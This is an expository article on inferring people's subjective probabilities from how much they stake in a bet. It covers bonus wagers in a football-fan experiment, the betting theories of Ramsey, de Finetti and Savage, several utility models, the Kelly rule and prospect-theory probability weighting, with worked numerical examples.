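# Inferring Subjective Probabilities from the Size of a Bet

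## Why bets are used to measure belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a particular person thinks an event is. Economists, psychologists and statisticians often try to infer this number from the person's bets, and can use the size of a bet as evidence. The amount someone puts at risk (the stake, or wager) depends on both how likely they think they are to win and how much they mind losing, so a researcher who sees only the stake has to separate the two.

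In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) asked American football fans to bet on their own predictions. Oddsmakers favored Seattle by 8 points in an upcoming game against Arizona. Each fan first predicted whether Seattle would win by at least 9, then imagined having a $7 bonus to give to charity and chose how much of it, in whole dollars, to bet on being right. With a $3 bet, the charity would get $10 if the fan was right and $4 if the fan was wrong. Betting nothing would leave the charity with $7 either way, and betting everything would leave it with $14 or nothing. Fans who went on to the main experiment later made the same choice with real donations.

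This is a bonus wager, in which a person stakes any part w of a bonus w0 and ends with w0 + w after a win or w0 − w after a loss. The bet is at even odds, so a win pays a profit equal to the stake. Seattle was more likely to win the game, but even odds are reasonable because the bet is about the 8-point margin (the point spread), which oddsmakers set to give a bet on either team about the same chance.

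Suppose a fan answers yes and stakes $3. If the fan wants the charity to have the money, the yes implies a probability above one half. The $3 stake suggests that the probability is some way above one half, and probably higher than in a game where the same fan stakes $1. The stake alone doesn't give a precise probability, because it also depends on how willing the fan is to take risks. In one common model of choice, a fan who would stake the full $7 once the probability reached 0.9 stakes $3 at about 0.72, while a bolder fan who would stake the full $7 at 0.7 stakes $3 at about 0.59. Limiting stakes to whole dollars makes the estimate slightly less precise. A $7 stake gives only a lower limit on the probability, since a fan who would have liked to stake $20 also has to stop at $7.

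A person's belief partly determines how much they stake, so a researcher can use the size of the bet to infer a belief that can't be observed directly. Equal differences in money need not reflect equal differences in belief. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three imaginary investors who want to put $4 million, $5 million and $6 million into a startup. Their probabilities that the company will succeed are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, respectively.

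### Why not simply ask?

A researcher could ask the fan for a percentage. This stated belief is easy to collect, but the fan loses nothing if it is wrong. A fan who says "90 percent" may have thought about it for only two seconds, or may be showing loyalty to Seattle. Professionals can have stronger reasons to distort what they report. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites a study concluding that both governors and non-governors on the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee were strategic in their forecasts.

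People can also be unsure of their own probabilities. In the last section of a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities, the statistician L. J. Savage called vagueness a major obstacle and observed that people often revise their first reactions considerably once they see what those reactions imply. Sono (2006) reprints the section at length with a commentary in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Having money on the outcome gives people a reason to make such revisions before they answer.

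Savage saw a further problem with plain opinions. A client who learns that an expert tends to be optimistic will start to discount the expert's opinions. An expert who suspects this will adjust in turn, and the two "may well be on the escalator to perdition." A bet that pays according to what happens, not how the client interprets the opinion, removes one of the expert's motives for adjusting.

Bets can measure fewer beliefs than questions can, because someone has to be able to settle a bet. If an oil company drills only where its geologist expects oil, nobody finds out whether there was oil at the sites the geologist advised against, so a bet on those sites can't be settled. The bettor should also have no other stake in the event. A Seattle supporter who dreads a defeat might bet against Seattle for consolation, and the bet would then be a poor guide to what that supporter expects.

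### Three ways of using a bet

Researchers can look for the odds at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of a bet. In the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes this using a psychologist, Ms A, and a subject, Mr B. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient. Ms A then picks a sum S, and Mr B pays her q times S in return for S if the event happens. If he names 0.7 and she picks $10, he pays $7 and collects $10 if the event occurs. But Ms A may also make S negative, in which case Mr B receives $7 and has to pay out $10 if the event occurs. Mr B must not know in advance whether S will be positive or negative, because he would name a low number if he knew he was buying the bet and a high one if he knew he was selling it. Since he doesn't know, he does best to name the probability he believes the event has.

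A simpler method is to offer a bet at fixed odds and see whether the person takes it. A single answer gives only a bound. Someone who accepts an even-odds bet on Seattle, for example, presumably thinks Seattle's chance is above one half. A series of offers narrows the range. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009) presented people with nine bookies, whose odds implied probabilities for an event A of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Each person had to bet on either A or its alternative, B, with every bookie, knowing that only one of the nine bets would count. At the first bookie, a $1 bet on A returns $10, which is very attractive to someone who gives A a probability of 0.75. That person bets on A up to and including the bookie at 0.7 and switches to B at 0.8. If the person cares only about average winnings, the switch places the belief between those two numbers. Outside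 the laboratory, Savage's geologist reveals an opinion about a well's yield by buying shares in it at a given price. Offers at several prices would reveal that opinion more exactly.

The remaining method fixes the odds and lets the person choose how much to bet. The bonus wager works this way, as does a variant that Andersen and colleagues mention in a footnote, in which people decide what fraction of $10 to bet before choosing a side. With betting quotients, or with bets to accept or refuse, a researcher can limit the effect of attitudes to risk by keeping the sums small, since a person's caution should matter little over a single dollar. Small sums do not work when the amount bet is the measurement. If the bonus were 7 cents, fans with any leaning at all would have little reason to hold some of it back, so they would all stake 7 cents, however cautious or confident they were. The stake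 is informative only when the money is large enough for people to hesitate over it, but then the stake partly reflects that hesitation.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

Measuring probability by bets was already an old idea when Savage took it up in *Psychological Probabilities* (1949). Bruno de Finetti had traced it back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti independently developed its modern form in the 1920s. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti, in Italy, had a full account by April 1928 and began publishing it in 1930. The best-known version appeared in 1937.

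Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Bets suit this purpose because their stakes and odds are numerical. He had also considered measuring the strength of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but rejected this because people hold many of their firmest beliefs with no feeling at all: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." He regarded betting as part of ordinary life, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

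Suppose someone will pay $7 for a ticket worth $10 if Seattle covers the spread, and $4 for a ticket worth $10 if it does not. Buying both tickets costs $11 and returns $10 whatever happens. Betting quotients that rule out a certain loss are called coherent. De Finetti's central result, which Ramsey also reached, is that a set of betting quotients is coherent exactly when it obeys the axioms of probability. So the numbers people give when they bet can be probabilities in the mathematical sense, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may still give different ones. De Finetti tried the method on his students, who gave betting quotients for Italian football matches. According to Gillies, he invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

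Ramsey thought the betting method "fundamentally sound" but saw faults in it. An extra pound means less to a person the more they already have, so the odds they accept reflect their finances as well as their opinion. People may also be unusually eager or reluctant to bet because they enjoy or dislike the excitement, and the offer of a bet may itself change what they think. Betting small sums reduces the problem of money's diminishing value, but Ramsey pointed out that it introduces a "reluctance to bother about trifles." He instead defined the stakes in units of utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. De Finetti, in his early papers, used money. Gillies sides with de Finetti because a suitable sum, small beside the person's wealth but big enough to make them think, is usually easy to find, whereas nobody has a satisfactory way to measure utility. This is a fair defense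 of betting quotients, but it helps much less when belief is inferred from the size of a stake, because a reluctant bettor will stake little however strong their belief.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces two lines of work on betting and utility that Savage brought together, the betting quotients of Ramsey and de Finetti and a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem showed that a person whose preferences follow certain axioms behaves as if maximizing a utility function. Savage's 1971 paper is mainly about scoring rules, formulas that pay people according to the probability they reported and what then happened. One well-known rule charges the square of the error. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a charge of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9, so a person who cares only about the average charge does best by reporting honestly. In a passage headed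 "Big money", Savage ran into much the same difficulty as Ramsey had 45 years before. Larger payments make experts think harder, but they also push experts toward reports that partly reflect what money is worth to them. He put his hopes in small or even symbolic payments.

### Basic terms

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how beliefs lead to choices. A person gives each possible sum of money a utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of ending up with that sum, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a fan's utility is the square root of the dollars that the charity receives, and the fan thinks the chance of winning the bet is 0.55. Keeping the $7 has a utility of about 2.65. Staking $3 has an expected utility of 0.55 × √10 + 0.45 × √4, or about 2.64, so the fan prefers to keep the $7.

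That fan is showing risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. Staking $3 would bring the charity $7.30 on average, more than the sure $7, yet the fan still turns it down. In expected utility theory, this comes from a utility function that flattens as money grows. Going from $7 to $10 adds 0.52 to this fan's utility, less than the 0.65 lost by dropping from $7 to $4. A risk-neutral fan, who cared only about the average, would stake the full $7 at any probability above one half.

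Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is based on how people seem to choose in practice. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If the fan thinks of the $7 as already the charity's, ending with $4 is a loss of $3, but if the fan starts from zero, it is a gain of $4. Losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor λ, called loss aversion. If λ is 2, a $3 loss weighs as much as a $6 gain.

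The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight ω(p), which is how much the outcome counts in the choice. With parameter values that Gabbay and colleagues treat as typical of experiments, a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.41, and a probability of 0.9 gets about 0.72. A fan can therefore think that Seattle has a 0.9 chance and still bet like someone who thinks it is 0.72, and a researcher who mistakes the decision weight for the fan's belief will put the belief too low.

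Log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are another way to write a probability p. For example, a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. Log odds are zero when p is one half and grow without limit as p nears 1. They matter here because in the simplest models the best stake rises in proportion to them.

Calibration is agreement between someone's probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives 0.7 to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. A fan could be badly calibrated even if a researcher recovered the fan's belief exactly from a stake. Seattle beat Arizona 35–6, so every stake on yes won, but one game isn't enough to tell whether fans who thought 0.6 or those who thought 0.9 judged Seattle's chances better.

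## How the best stake depends on belief under expected utility

The fan with square-root utility, who gives Seattle a 0.55 chance, would rather keep the $7 than stake $3. But staking $1 has an expected utility of 0.55 × √8 + 0.45 × √6, or about 2.658, slightly more than the 2.646 from keeping the $7. If the fan could stake any number of cents, the best stake would be $1.39. To infer a belief from a stake, a researcher assumes that the person chose the stake with the highest expected utility and works backward to the probability. The calculation requires a utility function, and different functions can give very different inferred probabilities.

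### The condition for the best stake

If u(x) is the utility of ending with x dollars and p is the probability of winning, staking w out of a bonus w0 has an expected utility of

p·u(w0 + w) + (1 − p)·u(w0 − w)

Suppose the person considers staking one more cent. Its value depends on marginal utility, u′(x), the extra utility from a little more money when one already has x. After a win the extra cent is worth u′(w0 + w), and after a loss it costs u′(w0 − w). Raising the stake is worthwhile as long as p·u′(w0 + w) is greater than (1 − p)·u′(w0 − w). At the best stake the two are equal, which means that

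u′(w0 + w) / u′(w0 − w) = (1 − p) / p

A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as they have more money. As the stake grows, each further cent won therefore adds less utility, and each further cent lost takes away more. Whelan (2023) points out in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* that only one stake can then satisfy the condition for the best stake.

At a stake of zero, both marginal utilities equal u′(w0), so the first cent is worth staking whenever p is above one half. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed more generally that a risk-averse person will accept any gamble with a positive average payoff if the stakes are small enough, a result that *Risk Aversion and Betting Decisions* (Whelan, 2026) presents to students. So in expected utility theory, risk aversion can explain why a fan who leans toward Seattle stakes very little, but not why that fan would refuse to stake even a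 cent.

For a risk-neutral person, u(x) = x and the expected utility is w0 + (2p − 1)w, so they stake the full $7 at any probability above one half. The stake is the same at 0.51 as at 0.99, so it shows which side the person favors but not how strongly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) note in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that people who enjoy risk also bet everything they have. A researcher can therefore use stakes to learn how confident people are only if those people are risk-averse.

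### Exponential utility

Gabbay and colleagues derive a stake from exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − e^(−θx))/θ, where θ is a positive number that measures risk aversion. Marginal utility is then e^(−θx), which falls by the same percentage with every extra dollar. Putting this into the condition for the best stake gives e^(−2θw) = (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms gives

w = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2θ)

or the whole bonus w0, if that is smaller. The best stake is proportional to the log odds. The size of the bonus has dropped out of the formula, so a fan who stakes $2.70 out of $7 would also stake $2.70 out of $70.

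Because θ is hard to picture, Gabbay and colleagues also describe risk aversion by p_max, the lowest probability at which a person stakes the whole bonus. If p_max is 0.9, θ is (ln 9)/14, or about 0.157 per dollar. The fan from the previous section, who stakes $3 at a probability of about 0.72, has this θ.

Solving the formula for the belief gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−2θw)). Each extra dollar staked multiplies the inferred odds by the same factor, about 1.37 for this fan. Stakes of $1 to $7 correspond to probabilities of about 0.58, 0.65, 0.72, 0.78, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The first dollar raises the inferred probability by almost 8 percentage points, and the seventh raises it by about 3.

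The stake rises faster as the belief gets stronger. The slope of the stake against p is 1/(2θp(1 − p)). This slope increases as p goes from one half towards 1, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks as p nears 1. At p = 0.9, the slope is nearly 2.8 times what it is at p = 0.5.

### The mean-variance approximation

For their main calculations, Gabbay and colleagues use a simpler formula, which treats a bet as a trade-off between its average gain and its variance. A $1 bet at even odds has an average gain of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p). Variance grows with the square of the stake, so with a risk aversion of α the value of staking w is (2p − 1)w − 4αp(1 − p)w². This is greatest at

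w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p))

Gabbay and colleagues credit the formula to *The Effects of Risk Aversion on Wagering* (Woodland and Woodland, 1991). Woodland and Woodland were asking why football bookmakers use point spreads when bookmakers in various other sports use odds. They suggest that risk-averse bettors stake more in total on spread bets, which would raise bookmakers' earnings because bookmakers take a percentage of all the money staked.

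In this formula, a stronger belief raises the stake both by increasing the average gain and by reducing the variance. The stake accelerates more sharply as belief rises than it does with exponential utility. If α is half of θ, the two formulas agree near p = 0.5, but the mean-variance stake is about 12 percent larger at 0.7 and twice as large at 0.9. If both formulas are instead set so that the fan first stakes the full $7 at 0.9, the mean-variance fan stakes only $1.50 at 0.7, compared with $2.70 for the exponential fan. A $3 stake then implies a belief of 0.80 under the mean-variance formula and 0.72 under the exponential one.

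Gabbay and colleagues say that the approximation is valid for small wagers. Whether a wager is small enough depends on the stake w multiplied by the person's risk aversion θ, not on the dollar amount alone. With exponential utility, θw at the best stake is half the log odds, however cautious the person is. At the best stake, θw is therefore small only when p is near one half.

*Compounding an Edge?* (Whelan, 2026) uses a slightly different approximation, in which the best stake rises in a straight line with the believed probability p instead of accelerating. It approximates utility around the bettor's starting wealth, which puts the penalty on the average squared return instead of the variance. An even-odds bet returns +1 or −1 per dollar, so its squared return is always 1, and the best stake as a share of wealth is (2p − 1) divided by the bettor's risk aversion. Both approximations have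 the right slope at p = 0.5, but neither is accurate enough to show whether the true curve bends upward beyond that point, which requires an exact solution.

### Power utility and the Kelly rule

Economists more often use power utility, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r), with the logarithm of x taking its place when r is 1. The number r is relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes risking a given share of their money. A value of 0.5 gives the same choices as the square-root utility of the fan above. Marginal utility is x^(−r), so at the best stake

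((w0 + w)/(w0 − w))^r = p/(1 − p)

Solving for the stake gives

w/w0 = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = (p/(1 − p))^(1/r)

An equivalent form is w/w0 = tanh(ln(p/(1 − p))/(2r)), where tanh starts at zero and levels off toward 1. The stake is now a fixed share of the bonus, so multiplying the bonus by ten would multiply the stake by ten.

For a fan with a $7 bonus who thinks the probability is 0.7, the odds are about 2.33. If r is 0.5, k is 2.33 squared, or 5.44, and the best stake is 4.44/6.44, or 69 percent, of the bonus, about $4.83. If r is 1, k is 2.33 and the best stake is exactly 40 percent of the bonus, $2.80. If r is 2, k is the square root of 2.33, or 1.53, and the best stake is $1.46. The table shows the best stakes at other probabilities. Its last two columns assume a fan who first stakes the full $7 at 0.9.

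| Probability | Power, r = 0.5 | Power, r = 1 | Power, r = 2 | Exponential | Mean-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $2.69 | $1.40 | $0.71 | $1.29 | $0.66 |
| 0.7 | $4.83 | $2.80 | $1.46 | $2.70 | $1.50 |
| 0.8 | $6.18 | $4.20 | $2.33 | $4.42 | $2.95 |
| 0.9 | $6.83 | $5.60 | $3.50 | $7.00 | $7.00 |

When r is 1, the share staked is 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule for even odds, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before they become common knowledge and can still bet at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each message is right only with probability p. Betting everything every time gives the highest average winnings, but a single wrong message leaves the gambler with nothing. With p = 0.7, the average fortune after ten such bets is about 29 times the starting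 sum, but the chance of having any money left is under 3 percent.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes the same fraction f of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate is p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f). This rate is greatest when f is 2p − 1. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, for which the best fraction is 20 percent. A player with $25 first bets $5 on heads, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss.

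The growth rate has the same form as expected logarithmic utility, but Kelly didn't assume that gamblers value money that way. The logarithm comes from reinvesting the winnings over many bets. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar every time. A bonus wager is closer to this case than to the private wire, because the fan bets only once. Kelly's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a fan to stake 2p − 1 of the bonus. A researcher who uses the rule to infer beliefs is assuming that r is 1.

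That assumption is open to doubt. The Kelly rule suits people with logarithmic utility, which most people probably don't have. According to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, most people are less tolerant of risk than the rule implies. The economist Paul Samuelson campaigned against treating the rule as general advice.

Gamblers often adjust for this by dividing the Kelly stake by r. In the same paper, Whelan shows that this shortcut generally describes the best bet poorly. For the fan with a $7 bonus and a belief of 0.9, the shortcut gives $2.80 when r is 2, though the best stake is $3.50. When r is 0.5, it gives $11.20, which is more than the fan's $7.

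### Does the stake always accelerate?

In the power utility columns, the amount that each additional 0.1 of probability adds to the stake depends on r. When r is 2, each step adds more than the one before, from 71 cents at first to $1.17 at the end. When r is 1, every step adds $1.40. When r is 0.5, the first step adds $2.69 and the last adds 65 cents.

The same pattern holds at every probability above one half. The second derivative of the power-utility stake shows that the curve bends upward when r(2p − 1) is greater than w/w0, and downward when it is smaller. If r is 1, the two are equal and the curve is straight. A person with r above 1 stakes less than the Kelly share 2p − 1, so r(2p − 1) is greater than w/w0 and the curve bends upward. If r is below 1, the person stakes more than the Kelly share and the curve bends downward.

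This limits a claim that Gabbay and colleagues make in the preprint of their football paper. They show that the stake accelerates with exponential utility, under both expected utility and prospect theory, and conclude that the result "is quite general". Covering two theories does make it broader, but both derivations use the same utility function. In the accepted version, they drop that phrase and state that the result comes from an exponential utility function, but they still attribute the shape of the curve to risk aversion as such. That goes too far, since a fan with r = 0.5 is risk-averse and has a curve that flattens.

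The difference comes from how the two utility functions treat outcomes near zero. Absolute risk aversion, a person's caution over a fixed sum, is constant in exponential utility. In power utility it equals r divided by the person's money, so it grows without limit as the money runs out. Each extra dollar staked brings the losing outcome closer to zero, so the fan needs a bigger increase in log odds to stake the next one. A fan with a high r stakes too little for this to matter much, so the stake still accelerates. A fan with r below 1 soon stakes most of the bonus, and the stake then grows more slowly because the losing outcome is close to zero.

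Gabbay and colleagues prefer exponential utility because it behaves well near zero. If a fan stakes $7 and loses, the charity gets nothing, and with power utility the marginal value of the first dollar is then infinite. The objection is reasonable, because with power utility over the bonus alone, a fan who could stake any number of cents would never stake the full $7 unless certain of winning. But avoiding the problem at zero isn't enough to make the stake accelerate as p rises. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also list quadratic utility, which has a finite marginal value at zero. At even odds it gives a stake of (2p − 1)(Y − w0), another straight line, where Y is the sum beyond which more money has no value to the person. Its drawback is that few people think extra money ever becomes worthless.

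Whether stakes accelerate or flatten as belief rises affects how differences in stakes correspond to differences in belief. Suppose three fans with the same attitude to risk stake $1, $3 and $5. If r is 2, their beliefs are about 0.64, 0.86 and 0.97, so the two who stake the most are closer in belief than the two who stake the least. If r is 1, the beliefs are about 0.57, 0.71 and 0.86, and the gaps are equal. If r is 0.5, they are about 0.54, 0.61 and 0.71, and the two who stake the least are closer. This matters for Gabbay and colleagues' explanation of why groups bet more after a discussion, which relies on the boldest members agreeing more easily because their beliefs are close. Their beliefs would be close if stakes accelerate, but not if they flatten.

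The choice of utility function has less effect on the shape of the relationship between stake and belief when the belief is weak, meaning close to the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared how much traders with various utility functions would buy of a contract that costs 33 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. For almost all of the functions, the amount rose roughly in a straight line with the trader's belief as long as that belief was within 10 to 20 percentage points of the price. The slopes still differed a great deal, so someone who uses the wrong slope will misread weak beliefs too.

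### Money outside the bonus

All these stakes are calculated for a fan who considers only the bonus, but standard expected utility theory applies to everything a person owns. If the fan has other money M, the power-utility stake becomes (M + w0)·tanh(ln(p/(1 − p))/(2r)), still capped at the whole bonus. A fan who keeps the winnings, has $10,000 in savings and has an r of 2 would stake the full $7 at any probability above 0.5007. Even with an r of 5, the threshold would be below 0.502.

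Larger values of r are hard to defend when the money is a person's total wealth. In the lecture on risk aversion, Whelan judges that a typical r is at least about 1 and that few people are above 5. Whelan gives the example of an even chance of losing 1 percent of one's wealth or gaining 1.1 percent, which only someone with an r above about 9 would refuse. A fan with $10,000 would need an r of around 1,570 to wait until their belief reached 0.9 before staking the full $7.

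So if people counted all their wealth, nearly everyone with any opinion would stake the whole bonus, and stakes would be as uninformative as those of a risk-neutral person. Giving the money to charity doesn't avoid the problem. An extra $7 barely changes a large charity's budget, so a fan who thought about its total funds would also stake everything. When people stake only part of a small bonus, the most likely explanation within expected utility theory is that they treat the bonus as separate money. The values of θ and r that fit their stakes then describe how they treat that bonus, so a researcher can't simply take a value of r from studies of savings or insurance.

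People may also count a little outside money when choosing a stake. If a fan with an r of 2 considers the bonus together with $13 of other funds, the best stake at a probability of 0.7 rises from $1.46 to $4.17. That fan stakes the full $7 from a probability of about 0.81, because losing would still leave $13, which answers Gabbay and colleagues' objection to power utility. The curve still bends in the same direction, since the extra money multiplies every stake below the cap by the same factor. A researcher who sees only the stake can't tell whether a fan has a low r or is counting other money.

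### Whole dollars and the cap

When fans can stake only whole dollars, the best stake under exponential utility is the best exact stake rounded to the nearest dollar. If a fan's best exact stake first reaches $7 at a belief of 0.9, a $3 stake covers beliefs from about 0.69 to 0.75, and a $6 stake covers about 0.85 to 0.885. The same fan could lean toward Seattle with a belief of up to about 0.54 and still stake nothing. Gabbay and colleagues also accept that a fan who stakes $0 may favor one team, but they explain this with decision weights, which can keep the best stake at zero even when fans can bet single cents.

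Rounding the stake causes less uncertainty about the fan's belief than not knowing how risk-averse the fan is. With power utility, a $3 stake covers beliefs from about 0.59 to 0.63 if r is 0.5, and from about 0.82 to 0.90 if r is 2.

A $7 stake, the largest allowed, is the least precise guide to a fan's belief. The fan with exponential utility stakes $7 at any belief from about 0.885 to certainty. At a belief of 0.97, this fan would like to stake about $11, so a researcher who reads the $7 stake as a belief of 0.9 puts the belief too low. With power utility, a fan with an r of 0.5 prefers $7 to $6 at beliefs above about 0.88. A fan with an r of 1 or more who counts only the bonus stakes the full $7 only when certain. Some fans in the football experiment staked the full $7. If they were maximizing power utility, they were certain, willing to stake more than the Kelly rule recommends, or counting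 money besides the bonus.

The cap also makes it harder to see which way the curve bends. An exponential fan's stake rises faster and faster until it reaches the $7 cap, then stays there. For a bold fan who reaches the cap at a belief of 0.7, the rising part is almost straight. At 0.6, that fan's best stake is $3.35, while a straight line from zero to $7 would give $3.50. The 15-cent difference is too small to see on a whole-dollar scale.

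## How probability weighting and loss aversion change the stake

Expected utility theory can't explain a fan who thinks Seattle is more likely to win but refuses to bet anything. Prospect theory can, because decision weights and loss aversion can each lower the stake.

### The weighting function

Gabbay and colleagues use a weighting function with two parameters, b and γ:

ω(p) = b·p^γ / (b·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

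The function is easier to follow in odds. It raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power γ, multiplies the result by b, and converts the new odds into a decision weight between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.9, for example, is odds of 9 to 1. With the typical values γ = 0.6 and b = 0.7, 9 to the power 0.6 is 3.74, and multiplying by 0.7 gives odds of 2.62 to 1, or a decision weight of 0.72.

The parameter γ controls how sharply a person distinguishes between probabilities. When it is below 1, it pulls all odds toward even. The parameter b raises or lowers all the weights together. At p = 0.5 the odds are 1, so γ has no effect and the weight is b/(1 + b), or 0.41 when b is 0.7. Someone with b below 1 is pessimistic and treats an even chance of winning as less than even. With both parameters at their typical values, a 5 percent chance counts as nearly 11 percent, while probabilities above about 0.29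 are underweighted. A fan who bets on the likelier side therefore always underweights the chance of winning.

These weights hardly depend on the exact formula. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a one-parameter function to the choices of 25 graduate students. With their median value for gains, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.42 and 0.71, almost the same as above. The two-parameter function is more convenient here because simple algebra turns a weight back into a probability. The one-parameter function has no simple inverse, so *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) used an approximate one. The one-parameter function also needs a parameter above 0.279, because at lower values it sometimes gives a higher probability a lower weight.

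### The weighted stake

When both outcomes of a bet are gains, the better outcome gets the weight ω(p) and the worse one gets the rest, 1 − ω(p). Staking w is then worth

ω(p)·u(w0 + w) + (1 − ω(p))·u(w0 − w)

This is the expected utility expression with ω(p) in place of p. With exponential utility, the best stake was the log odds divided by 2θ. Now it is the log odds of the decision weight divided by 2θ, and those are ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)). The stake becomes

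w = [ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p))] / (2θ)

If the formula gives a negative number, the fan stakes nothing, and if it gives more than the bonus, the fan stakes the whole bonus.

Gabbay and colleagues compare two fans who each start staking the whole bonus when the probability reaches 0.9. For a fan with a $7 bonus and no probability weighting, θ is about 0.157, as in the previous section. A fan with typical weighting treats 0.9 as 0.72, so staking everything at that point takes more tolerance for risk, and this fan's θ is only 0.069. The table shows their stakes, along with those of a third fan who has typical weighting and a θ of 0.157.

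| Probability | No weighting, θ = 0.157 | Weighting, θ = 0.069 | Weighting, θ = 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.29 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $2.70 | $1.10 | $0.48 |
| 0.8 | $4.42 | $3.46 | $1.51 |
| 0.9 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $3.06 |

To get from a stake back to a belief, the formula can be rearranged as

p/(1 − p) = (e^(2θw)/b)^(1/γ)

For a $3 stake and a θ of 0.069, e^(2θw) is 1.51. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2.16, and raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.78. Without weighting, the same stake implied 0.72. The difference is larger for small stakes. A $1 stake implies 0.69 with weighting and 0.58 without, while a $6 stake implies 0.88 with weighting and 0.87 without. Weighting therefore narrows the difference in belief between a fan who stakes $6 and one who stakes $1 from 0.29 to 0.18.

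The first two fans are similar at high probabilities only because both stake the full $7 bonus at 0.9. The fan with weighting is pessimistic about chances but willing to take risks with money, which hides much of the pessimism. If this fan also has a θ of 0.157, they stake only $3.06 at 0.9 and don't stake the full bonus until about 0.986. A $3 stake then implies a belief of 0.90.

The right comparison depends on where θ comes from. If the researcher has only observed how confident people are when they stake everything, the first two columns of stakes are the right ones to compare. If another experiment measured θ separately from weighting, the researcher can put that value straight into the weighted formula. A θ estimated by assuming no weighting already includes some of the person's pessimism, so using it with b = 0.7 counts that pessimism twice.

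Gabbay and colleagues also argue that weighting makes the stake accelerate as belief rises. The decision weight is below the probability until both reach 1, so it has to rise increasingly fast to close the gap. But with exponential utility, the stake accelerates even without weighting. Weighting only multiplies the log odds by γ and shifts the result down by a constant.

Weighting matters more with power utility. Without it, the stake flattens if relative risk aversion r is below 1 (see the previous section). With weighting, the stake as a share of the bonus is tanh([ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p))]/(2r)). If b is below 1 and r is at least γ, the stake accelerates at every belief that leads to a bet. When γ is 0.6, the stake therefore accelerates for a fan with an r of 0.7. Even when r is 0.5, it accelerates up to a belief of about 0.84. Gabbay and colleagues' claim that stakes generally accelerate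 is thus more plausible if people weight probabilities in the typical way.

### Beliefs that lead to no bet

A fan who thinks Seattle has a 0.6 chance of covering the spread gives that outcome a weight of 0.47 when considering a bet on Seattle. The first cent staked would bring 0.47 of a cent in weighted gains and cost 0.53 of a cent in weighted losses, so the fan doesn't stake it. Betting on Arizona is even less attractive, since a 0.4 chance gets a weight of 0.35. The fan therefore keeps the whole $7 despite thinking Seattle is more likely to cover.

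The two weights, 0.47 and 0.35, add up to only 0.83, and the missing 0.17 goes to whichever outcome would be worse for the fan. The fan therefore gives a Seattle success a weight of 0.47 when betting on Seattle, but 0.65 when betting on Arizona, because it would then lose the bet. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) explain in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* that this sudden change of weights produces first-order risk aversion, a caution that remains however small the bet is, whereas under expected utility caution disappears as the stake shrinks.

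The fan starts to bet when ω(p) passes one half. Setting the top of the stake formula to zero gives

p = 1/(1 + b^(1/γ))

For the typical values this is 0.64. By the same reasoning, the fan bets on Arizona only if Seattle's chance is below 0.36. Between these limits, the best stake is zero. Neither θ nor w0 appears in the expression, so the range is the same for a bolder fan or a larger bonus. The range doesn't depend on the utility function either, as long as that function has no kink at w0. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the upper limit is about 0.65.

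Pessimism creates the range, and a low γ widens it. If b is 1, there is no range, whatever γ is. If b is 0.7 and γ is 1, the range runs from 0.41 to 0.59. Lowering γ to 0.6 makes the person respond less to differences in probability, so they need a stronger belief to overcome the same pessimism.

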